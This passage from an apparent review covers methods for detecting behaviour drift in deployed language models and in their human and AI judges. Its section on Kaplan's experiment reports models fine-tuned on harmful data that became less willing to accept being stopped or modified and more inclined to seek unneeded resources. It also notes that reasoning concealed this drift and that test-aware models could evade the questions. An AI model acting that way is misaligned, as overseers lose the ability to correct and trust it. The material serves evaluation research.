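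A null test has to repeat every step that could vary between the real measurements. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model configurations twice, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two, the number expected by chance. But moving an unmodified model to another server shifted its results by up to about 3 points, which two samples from the same server could not have shown.

When a test finds no change, the evaluator should report how large a change it could have missed. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, the estimated drift was −1.2 points (90% interval −2.9 to +0.9). In another, it was −4.7 points (−9.2 to +0.3). Both intervals include zero, but the second is compatible with a fall of 9 points. Kaplan reports the smallest range centred on zero that contains each interval, here ±2.9 and ±9.2 points, so readers can decide whether a change of that size would matter.

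### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose the insurer's assistant gets one percentage point worse every month, and the insurer's alarm goes off if a month's result is at least three points worse than the previous month's. Without sampling error, the alarm never goes off, yet after a year the assistant is twelve points worse. If the insurer had compared each result with the first month's, the alarm would have gone off after three months.

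*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used a moving baseline for its hourly checks of commercial models. It compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if the difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This works well for detecting a sudden replacement of the model, but it could miss a series of small changes.

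If the first month's sample was unusually good by chance, every later month will look worse against a fixed baseline. A larger baseline sample reduces this risk. With 9,000 answers in the baseline and 900 in each later test, the threshold falls from 2.8 to 2.1 points. The insurer should also store the original answers, because the provider may withdraw the old version and make retesting impossible. A fixed set of questions can also become less relevant as customers start asking about other things. It makes sense to use both a moving baseline, to date sudden changes, and a fixed one, to catch gradual changes.

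Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Twelve independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Comparisons that share a baseline aren't independent, so the exact figure will differ, but the evaluator still needs a stricter threshold for each test.

Some changes are too small to trip an alarm even against a fixed baseline. *Log Probability Tracking* suggests trying cumulative-sum charts, which add up small deviations over time. Each month, the evaluator could take the drop from the baseline, subtract one point for noise, and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. A permanent drop of two points would never trip the three-point alarm, but the total would reach five after five months.

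Distance from a baseline also counts improvement as drift. When Chen and colleagues used a popular trick for getting around safety training, GPT-4 directly answered 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. An alarm based on distance would treat this 47-point fall the same as a 47-point rise. Change can also be desirable within a conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, want an assistant to keep a user's known preferences when the user makes an ambiguous remark, but to update them when the user has changed their mind. An assistant with zero drift would never make that update. Evaluators can use an unsigned distance, such as a divergence, to find changes, but then have to judge whether each change was for the better.

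### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The dispute over Chen and colleagues' comparison of now-obsolete models shows how hard it is to interpret drift. In the best-known test, the models had to say whether a number was prime. The revised version of the paper used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. It had also largely stopped writing out its working, although it was prompted to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

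The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the first version of the paper in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that all the numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the models were equally bad at the task and only their default guess had changed.

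Chen and colleagues included composite numbers in their revised paper and still found a large fall, probably because their composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor removed numbers with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in the range, about four-fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may have detected these small factors and answered "prime" when it found none, which would explain both results.

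Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a change in a model's behaviour doesn't mean it has lost a capability. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is cheaper and affects which of those capabilities the model uses in response to a given prompt. An update is therefore less likely to remove a capability, though it still could. Evaluators can check whether a capability that seems lost is still there by changing the prompt or the way they mark answers.

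In the coding test, for example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version put formatting marks around its code, and when Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, it scored 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. The model had become better at writing code but worse at following the instruction to output only code. A company that ran the output automatically would still have seen most of its programs fail, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can hurt users as much as a real loss of ability.

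Testing a model on only two dates can also miss changes between them. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly and found that ChatGPT's score for identifying emotions in text rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September. Comparing only June with September would have shown almost no change. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

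### Repeated tests of deployed models

*Log Probability Tracking* used a cheaper method that doesn't involve marking answers. Every hour, its software sent each access point the letter "x" and requested a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Log probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the method averages each token's values over many requests in each of two periods, then averages the absolute differences between the periods. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives that analyse the text of the replies.

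Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. The 19 OpenAI access points showed none. But the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the changes was probably a superficial update to how text was split into tokens. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the access points the researchers could reach on a large gateway provided them.

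An alarm of this kind shows that the probabilities after "x" have changed, but not whether the model has become more likely to give dangerous advice. It is best used to decide when to run a fuller set of questions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends that companies group those questions by risk and block an update that fails the standard for any group. In its exploratory tests on several model versions, targeted questions revealed deterioration that overall scores missed.

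Kirgis and colleagues found from actual conversations that ChatGPT-5's behaviour reversed within two months. They accessed the model through a name that OpenAI provides for testing the model behind its chat website, so some change was to be expected, but the name did not indicate it. Their two human graders agreed only moderately on individual turns, with a correlation of 0.41, although the main results were the same whichever grader they used.

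Providers' terms can make such testing harder. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers either restricted benchmarking or banned some competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside evaluation. There is also little evidence on whether deployed models stay calibrated, because Chen's and Kirgis's teams measured the models' answers but not whether their confidence still matched their accuracy.

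### Kaplan's test with known doses of harmful data

When a deployed model changes, outsiders don't know how large the change was, so they can't check how sensitive their test is. In October 2026, Kaplan addressed this by creating drift deliberately. He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Each model's baseline was the version trained only on correct answers.

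Three sets of questions measured the effect. The first had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would turn down resources or powers its task didn't require. The second, of the same size, was about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. The third had 35 harmful requests that it should refuse. A separate language model classified the replies, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it classified 600 of them again. Most of the noise came from the tested models' randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

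Kaplan chose the first two sets after a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour. In that run, the overall score of the model trained only on harmful answers fell by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), which is not a clear change. But its score for turning down unneeded resources fell by about 18 points, and its score for accepting oversight fell by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. If five of seven equally weighted scores stay the same and the other two fall by 18 and 16 points, the average falls by less than 5 points.

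Picking the largest effects from a noisy run tends to exaggerate them, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments. On these questions, the first score fell by about 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17.

The table shows the drift in that score, in percentage points, and the share of harmful answers to medical questions that weren't in the training data.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
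|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Drift, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers looked unchanged until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same trained models' answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, although the drift at 25% was within the noise. A company that tested the model trained on 75% harmful data with reasoning on would have found nothing wrong. If it later turned reasoning off to save money, the model would have given harmful answers to 42% of the medical questions.

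A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment on the 75% version, the drift was about 21 points without reasoning and about 5 after 256 tokens of it. The model didn't seem to be planning harmful answers and then disguising them, because fewer than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

Kaplan suggests that the training may mainly have changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the drift from about 23 points to 15, which suggests that the mere presence of a reasoning phase has some effect, though this result is less certain. Part of the gap arises because reasoning pushed every version's score close to 100%, leaving less room for differences,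 but this can't account for all 30 points.

Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations along directions associated with particular traits. At a harmful share of 75%, Qwen's reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful version, in line with its answers without reasoning. But training on correct advice had already moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content did, without making the model's answers less aligned. The reading is therefore a good way to detect that a model has changed, but a poor guide to whether the change is harmful.

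Fine-tuning affected Qwen far more than harmful examples in a conversation did. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original model's context, its score on the first set of questions barely changed. But the model ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 test questions, compared with none when the examples were correct. Counting only completed answers would have hidden this change.

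The study's main limitation is that it used two small open models and harmful data that Kaplan added deliberately, so it doesn't show how much ordinary provider updates change large commercial models. It also covered only chat. Kaplan trained most versions only once, and none with a harmful share between 75% and 90%, so the share at which drift began to appear even when Qwen reasoned is uncertain. The smallest drift that the questions about unneeded resources could detect was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned, and 6.5 to 11 points when it didn't or when Kaplan tested Llama. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

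Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could have passed them. Among the questions about unneeded resources, there was no less drift on those that looked most like a test than on the others, but Kaplan didn't study a model that hides drift on purpose.

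## Separating change in the model from change in its judges

A company that scores a deployed model for months rarely keeps the same judges throughout. Reviewers join and leave, and providers update AI judges. An evaluator can allow for this by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = state of the model − severity of the rater + noise

The state is the quality the evaluator wants to track. Rater severity is how much lower one rater scores than another on the same material, so one rater has to be the zero point. Noise is everything else, such as an unusually hard question or a careless mark.

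Averaging many ratings removes most of the noise. It doesn't remove severity, which enters the average in proportion to each rater's share of the work. The difference between two months is therefore

change in average rating = change in the model − change in average severity + noise

If the stricter raters do more of the work in the second month, average severity rises and the model appears to have got worse.

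### An interviewing agent and its reviewers

The effect can be large enough to hide months of progress. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper from October, studied an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches on nine areas, such as conversation structure, response delay and sound quality. Reviewer A took part in every batch and worked alone until late May, when reviewer B joined and took over roughly half of the scoring.

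Within the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Giving B half the ratings therefore lowers the average by 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.40 standard deviations, even if the agent hasn't changed. That is twice the largest change the researchers measured around any software release.

Something close to this happened between 9 May and 10 August, when the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. B rated 43% of the August batch, which lowered the batch's average by 0.34. Corrected for this, the scores show that the agent improved by 0.48. Over the whole period, the raw scores show almost no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month), while the adjusted scores rise by 0.102 a month. Once the researchers smoothed out the noise between batches, the total improvement was 0.53.

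Severity also depended on what the reviewers were judging. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on response delay but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and the two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen. Although stricter overall, B flagged critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points. Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would correct the overall average but leave most areas wrong, so Zhang and Esposito estimate severity separately for each area.

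### Linking raters through shared work

The correction is possible only because A and B scored some of the same batches. Suppose a reviewer gives the insurer's assistant an average of 7.0 out of 10 in May and then leaves, and her replacement gives it 6.6 in June (invented figures). The assistant may have got worse or the replacement may be stricter, and we can't determine which from these scores. If the first reviewer instead stays on to score half of June's answers and gives them an average of 7.2, the assistant has improved by 0.2 points and the replacement is 0.6 points stricter.

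Two raters can be compared even if they never score the same batch. If A and B share one batch, and B and C share a later one, B's scores link A's to C's. A rating design is connected if such chains link all the raters and batches. Each link adds error, so longer chains give less precise comparisons. Zhang and Esposito recommend having two raters score part of every batch and keeping at least one rater throughout.

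The method assumes that nobody assigns answers to raters according to difficulty. If B had received the harder interviews, he would have looked stricter than he was. It also assumes that each rater's severity stays constant. Zhang and Esposito checked this by calculating the gap between A and B in each of the nine batches both had rated. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.015). They consider the correction good enough to show change over several months, but not to establish the agent's level in any one batch. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no correction, rise by 0.124 a month.

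This check can't detect a change that both reviewers share. If A and B had become more lenient together, the gap between them would have stayed the same and the agent would have appeared to improve. Support tickets, an outside measure, give some reassurance. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But only some candidates who have a bad interview complain, and the candidates changed. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for those posted in August.

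### How long an evaluation stays useful

Even a well-adjusted score goes out of date as the agent changes. Zhang and Esposito estimate how quickly this happens with

uncertainty after *h* weeks = √(P + q × h)

where P is the variance of the estimate at the last batch and q is the variance the agent's movement adds each week. They count only movement that the firm's log of software releases doesn't explain, because the firm can schedule a new test after each release.

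The interviewing agent's weekly movement has a standard deviation of 0.086. The published figures imply an uncertainty of about 0.05 at the last batch, so the uncertainty four weeks later is √(0.05² + 4 × 0.086²), or 0.18. After about five weeks it reaches 0.20, the size of the largest change around a release. A firm that had stopped testing could then not tell whether a change that large had occurred.

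The five-week figure is very imprecise. With only 14 batches, the 95% interval for the weekly movement gives a horizon of one to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes gradual movement, whereas the agent's score changed mainly in a few jumps. One of these came in late May, with no release to explain it. Excluding that jump as well as the releases reduces the estimated weekly movement to zero. A test result for this agent could therefore have stayed accurate for months or gone out of date in a day.

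Zhang and Esposito suggest that the jump came from an unlogged change, either an update by the model's provider or a different mix of candidates. The reviewers could also have caused it, because it falls between the first batch B scored and the next. The adjusted scores are on A's scale, so if A became more lenient after B arrived, that would produce the same jump.

### Anchor items and AI judges

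Anchor items can reveal a shift that all the raters share. The evaluator stores a fixed set of answers and has the current raters score them again from time to time. The answers can't change, so a systematic change in their scores must come from the raters.

They are especially useful with AI judges, whose severity can change suddenly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below. But the models' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference does not affect correlation. An evaluator who chose a judge by correlation alone could easily pick a very harsh one.

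Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would see its pupils' scores fall sharply even if their writing had not changed. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli tested, while detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Sunkavalli had expected severity to change without affecting weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement. Kappa also changed in four of the five cases, but it doesn't show whether a judge has become harsher or more lenient.

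A judge's scores on the anchor items are worth storing, as are the tested model's answers, because a model can become unavailable. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

Anchor items that people have also scored can bring an AI judge's scores closer to the human scale. With 100 such essays, correcting each judge's average offset reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays, which correcting the average can't remove. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were also harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, so a single correction would favour the weaker writers. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that don't identify their raters, and some of the remaining error may come from those raters.

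When an AI judge's scores for a product fall, the team has to decide whether the product or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing anchor items, which humans have already labelled, into the stream of new answers. One alarm monitors the product's scores, and another monitors the gap between the judge's current scores for the anchors and their original human labels. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or within a set period after it, the method attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the product.

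Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 real answers, changing the judge after the 300th. One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. When the method used 200 anchors and re-scored one for every five new answers, it detected the change in all 60 runs. When it used 50 anchors and re-scored one for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in four of 60.

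Too few anchors can lead to a false alarm about the product, which can be worse than a missed alarm. In another test, Li made the judge much harsher and left the product unchanged. The sparse set-up wrongly flagged the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product alarm went off long before the anchor alarm. A team relying on it would have withdrawn a good update. The larger set-up never made this mistake on the same data.

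The method can also hide a real decline in the product. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, which counts as correct. But the product had also got worse in half of the 120 runs, and the method reports only one cause. After fixing the judge, the team still has to test the product again.

### When people change their standards

Li assumes the human labels on the anchors remain valid, but people may score the same material differently a few weeks later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six AI-generated ideas and one control idea from a published paper. The control was the same in both rounds, but participants didn't know an idea would be repeated.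 After the first round, the team fitted an AI evaluator to the participants' ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second.

The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, on a scale from 0 to 10. That looks like a benefit of fitting the evaluator to human judgement, but the unchanged control idea rose by 0.44. To correct for this, the team subtracted each participant's change on the control from the same person's change on the AI ideas:

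corrected gain = 0.29 − 0.44 ≈ −0.15

The exact figure is −0.156, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The team concluded that the gains disappeared once they accounted for drift in human standards.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the raw rise of 0.29 doesn't show the evaluator helped. The corrected interval includes gains larger than 0.29. The interval for the control's own rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so standards may not have changed at all. A single participant's rating of the control would have to move by more than 4.4 points to stand out from that person's ordinary inconsistency. Averaging over 63 people reduces this noise, but a lot remains because each person had only one control idea.

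A single control idea also can't show whether people had become more generous in general or had only come to like that idea more. They were seeing it for the second time, and it came from published work that they rated well above the AI ideas. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. Among the ideas that appeared in only one round, the second-round ideas scored 0.57 higher, yet the overall rise was only 0.29. A rough calculation, which treats every participant as having the average overlap, implies that scores for the repeated AI ideas hardly changed. A general rise in generosity should have raised those scores too.

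Zhang, Wang and Chen used one control to keep the survey short, and they acknowledge the limits of doing so. Four repeated controls per person would roughly halve the noise from the control, if the errors in a person's ratings are independent. Controls of varying quality, some written by people and some by AI, would also help show whether the change was general.

### When judges and people adjust to each other

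An AI judge and the human raters it is meant to imitate can also influence each other. Developers retune the judge to match recent human ratings, and the raters may see the judge's scores before giving their own. Agreement between the judge and the raters then rises even if neither has become more accurate.

In an invented example, people and a judge repeatedly score the same stored answers. In each round, the people see the judge's scores and move their own a quarter of the way towards them. The developer then retunes the judge so that its scores move halfway towards the people's.

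| | People's average | Judge's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| After one round | 6.50 | 7.25 | 0.75 |
| After two rounds | 6.69 | 6.97 | 0.28 |
| After three rounds | 6.76 | 6.86 | 0.11 |

The people now rate the same answers 0.76 points higher than they did at the start. If the original average of 6.00 was right, the human reference has become less accurate. A report on the judge's agreement with people would still show excellent progress, because the gap between them has almost closed.

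Comparing the judge with the original human labels wouldn't reveal this, because on that test the judge has improved, from 2.00 points too high to 0.86. The evaluator also has to ask people to re-score the stored answers without seeing the judge's scores. Some of these people should be newcomers who have never worked with the judge, because regular raters may have adopted its standards. If the newcomers average about 6.0 and the regulars 6.8, contact with the judge is the likely cause of the difference.

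The model under test may also be trained on the judge's scores. It then learns to produce whatever the judge and human raters currently score highly, and the raters get used to seeing more of it. Ratings can keep rising without the answers becoming more useful.

### Following a new standard or correcting for it

A change in human standards isn't always an error. The people in the example may have come to agree more with the judge because it detected mistakes they had missed. Whether to follow the new standard depends on why it changed and what the evaluator wants to know.

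Suppose the insurer's reviewers approve 80% of the assistant's answers in January and 70% in June. In June they also re-score the stored January answers, without knowing which month each answer comes from, and approve only 60% of them. The reviewers have become stricter, because their approval rate for the same answers fell by 20 percentage points. By the June standard, the assistant improved by 10 points, from 60% to 70%, even though its raw approval rate fell.

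To find out whether the assistant changed, the insurer has to hold the standard fixed, so it should compare 60% with 70%. To decide whether the assistant is good enough for today's customers, it should use June's 70%, provided the new standard is justified. If the reviewers became stricter because a regulator now requires answers to explain exclusions clearly, the new standard is justified, and the insurer should retune its AI judge to the June ratings and stop quoting the January figure. If they became stricter because they were tired or a recent complaint had made them nervous, the insurer should correct for the change instead.

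Raters' explanations can help distinguish these cases, as can an answer key where one exists. Correcting is the safer default unless the evaluator can state and defend a reason not to. A judge that the developer keeps refitting to the latest ratings follows every change in the raters, including changes caused by fatigue or by the judge's own influence on them.

In the Duke study, participants did not significantly change the weight they gave to originality, clarity and other criteria, even though their overall scores varied. If that holds elsewhere, much of the drift in human ratings is a change in how generously people use the scale, which should be corrected for. But a test with 63 participants could have missed modest changes in those weights.

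When a new standard is worth following, the evaluator can keep old results comparable by scoring the old and new anchor items once under each standard. Li also recommends refreshing the anchors periodically if the human standard changes.

### Whether users notice

Users' reactions could replace some of this work if users reliably noticed when a model's behaviour changed. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested 246 people on changes within a conversation. The participants read a chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the same traits. The study compared both sets of ratings with scores from the model's internal activations.

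When people could not see those scores, their ratings after the chat were less accurate than their predictions before it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing chatbot. After a second session without the scores, people felt better able to predict the chatbot's behaviour but were no better at it. Showing the internal scores during the chat reduced the error modestly.

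These results are hard to interpret because people's judgements were marked against the model's internal scores. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest empathy rating, while the internal score was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, although the replies did read as supportive. As a judgement of what the chatbot wrote, the rating may have been correct. The display also showed people the same kind of scores that the researchers used to mark their judgements. The study used one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and didn't test whether people notice when a provider replaces one version with another.

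Trained reviewers can notice a large change that their checklist misses. The interview firm also had reviewers score a test version of its agent, and the same person did almost all of the scoring. Between May and early summer, that version's average score for overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while its scores in the nine areas barely changed. Zhang and Esposito couldn't determine what the reviewer had seen, but the faulty version never reached candidates.

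## Composite indices that have been proposed

Measuring calibration, agreement and drift produces many numbers, and managers often want just one. A composite index rescales several measures, weights them and combines them into a single number.

There are good reasons to want a single number. A buyer comparing ten models can't easily weigh a dozen measures for each. A developer can track one number across releases to see whether its models' behaviour is improving as fast as their capabilities. A company or regulator can require a minimum score for deployment. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for moving an agent from a pilot into production, though they would set separate ones for consistency and safety. A public ranking also puts pressure on the developers at the bottom, whereas a table of twelve mixed results lets almost every developer point to a measure on which it does well.

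An evaluator could also get a single number without a composite, by counting how often a model obviously behaves worse than it is able to. Trained labellers would read a sample of its answers, along with a description of what the developer and the user want and a list of what the model can and can't do. They would count an answer as misaligned if, for example, the model got a fact wrong that it gets right in another context, or did much better after a rewording that added no information. They wouldn't count mistakes the model isn't able to avoid.

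If labellers read 1,000 answers, mark 30 as clearly misaligned and can't decide about another 50 (invented figures), the misalignment rate is between 3% and 8%. That figure is easy to understand, and a company could set a limit for it, such as 2%. The company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2% only if labellers found no more than 12 misaligned answers in 1,000. But the count treats a rude reply the same as a dangerous one, and it misses any deception that labellers can't detect. The published indices mostly combine automatic measures.

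### One score for calibration, robustness and uncertainty

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2025), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose the Composite Reliability Score (CRS) and apply it to ten open models on five sets of questions. It has three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

calibration C = 1 − ECE ÷ (largest ECE among the models tested)
robustness R = 1 − (average drop in accuracy ÷ average accuracy on the original questions)
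uncertainty U = (AUROC − 0.5) ÷ 0.5
CRS = (C + R + U) ÷ 3

To measure robustness, Salla and colleagues altered the questions by swapping letters, translating them into German and back, and replacing key words with near-synonyms. A model that keeps 78% of its original accuracy on the altered questions scores 0.78.

The uncertainty part measures discrimination. The researchers estimated uncertainty in two ways. One used disagreement among three copies of a model trained from different random starting points, and the other used ten runs of a single copy with parts of the network randomly switched off. They kept whichever version gave the higher AUROC, which was the three-copy version for every model. The uncertainty part therefore describes a group of three models, although most users would run only one.

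The calibration part of the index depends on which other models are in the comparison. Falcon-7B had the highest ECE of the ten models (0.062), so it scores 0 by definition. *The Alignment Paradox* measured an ECE of 0.264 in one aligned model. If a model with that ECE were added to the comparison, Falcon-7B's calibration score would rise from 0 to 0.77 with no change in Falcon-7B.

That makes the two fixed cut-offs in the CRS hard to defend. Salla and colleagues describe a score of 0.8 or more as high reliability, suitable for deployment with minimal supervision. They say that scores from 0.6 to 0.8 call for human oversight and that models with lower scores are unsuitable where safety is critical. They give no evidence that models scoring above 0.8 cause fewer problems when people rely on them.

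The components also have unequal influence despite their equal weights. The published values for the calibration component range from 0 to 0.91, while robustness ranges from 0.51 to 0.78 and uncertainty from 0.41 to 0.73. When we average the published components, calibration accounts for about 60% of the gap between the best and worst models, even though their ECEs differ by only 3 percentage points. Salla and colleagues acknowledge that measuring against the worst model can exaggerate small gaps.

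### Recomputing the published scores

The CRS is a plain average, so anyone can check it. The last two columns of this table are recalculations. The first averages the three published parts. The second uses the paper's formulas to calculate C and U from the published ECE and AUROC values, and keeps the published R.

| Model | Published C, R, U | Published CRS | Average of published parts | With C and U recalculated |
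|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91, 0.78, 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84, 0.74, 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87, 0.76, 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81, 0.70, 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81, 0.69, 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.71, 0.68, 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68, 0.66, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
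| Mistral-7B | 0.52, 0.65, 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16, 0.54, 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00, 0.51, 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Seven of the published composite scores match their components, but the bottom three are too high. The error for Falcon-7B is 0.21, far more than rounding could produce. Mistral-7B should score 0.58, which moves it from the middle tier to the lowest.

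The parts don't follow from the measurements either. Mistral-8x22B has an ECE of 0.031, half of Falcon-7B's, so its calibration part should be 0.50. The published 0.91 would require an ECE of about 0.006. Salla and colleagues say they correct the predictions' confidence before computing the CRS, but the lowest corrected ECE they report for this model, 0.025, gives only 0.60. The paper doesn't list the models' accuracies, so readers can't check the robustness parts.

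Recalculating C and U changes the ranking less than the tiers. Mistral-8x22B still comes first and the three small models still come last. But no model reaches the top tier and five of the ten fall into the lowest, so the advice on how much supervision each model needs changes considerably.

That advice is sensitive to the choice of weights, even if the published component scores are correct. Salla and colleagues report that two other sets of weights left the top and bottom of the ranking unchanged. But under one of those sets (0.2 for calibration, 0.5 for robustness and 0.3 for uncertainty), Mistral-8x22B scores 0.79 and drops out of the top tier, leaving no models in it.

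Salla and colleagues posted the paper on 30 December 2025, and no later version or correction seems to have appeared. Until one does, the published CRS values aren't a sound basis for choosing a model.

### Scores for change over time

The CRS describes a model at one moment. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index for teams of AI agents, which tracks how far their behaviour moves from a baseline. The index combines twelve measures in four groups.

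| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity of answers, similarity of written reasoning, stability of calibration |
| Tool use | 0.25 | which tools the agents choose, in what order and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | agreement among agents, messages needed to hand over a task, whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | variation in answer length, new kinds of error, how often people intervene |

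The index averages the three measures in each group and then applies the weights. A value of 1 means perfect stability. Each measure must first be converted to a scale from 0 to 1, but the definition doesn't give the conversions. The choice of conversion matters a lot because some of the raw measures, such as Kullback-Leibler divergence, have no upper limit. Two companies could follow the definition and get different values for the same agents.

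Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", yet it makes up a third of the lowest-weighted group, or less than 7% of the index. If that measure fell from 1 to 0 and every other measure stayed at 1, the index would still be 0.93. The alarm goes off only when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

The baseline is an agent team's first 20 interactions, which is a small sample. Using it also assumes that the team started well. If the agents spent those interactions learning what the user wanted, later improvement would lower the index.

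The evidence comes entirely from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in areas such as financial analysis, giving the agents behaviour patterns meant to resemble GPT-4 and two Claude models. Agents completed 50.6% of tasks in workflows where the index fell below 0.70, compared with 87.3% where it stayed above 0.85. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they aren't evidence that real agents drift this much or that the index would predict their failures. The drifting systems also needed about three times as many human interventions, but intervention is one of the index's twelve inputs, so some of that association follows from how the index is calculated.

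Some of the simulated results are inconsistent. Rath reports that the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 and by 0.19 per 50 between the 300th and the 400th, which adds up to a fall of 0.54. But the fastest-declining of the four groups lost only 46% of its value over 500 interactions, and a weighted average can't fall further than the group that falls most. The figures may describe different sets of workflows, though Rath doesn't say so.

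In the simulation, adding examples from the baseline period to the agents' prompts was the most effective single remedy. Doing so would tend to raise an index that measures similarity to the baseline, whether or not the agents' work improved.

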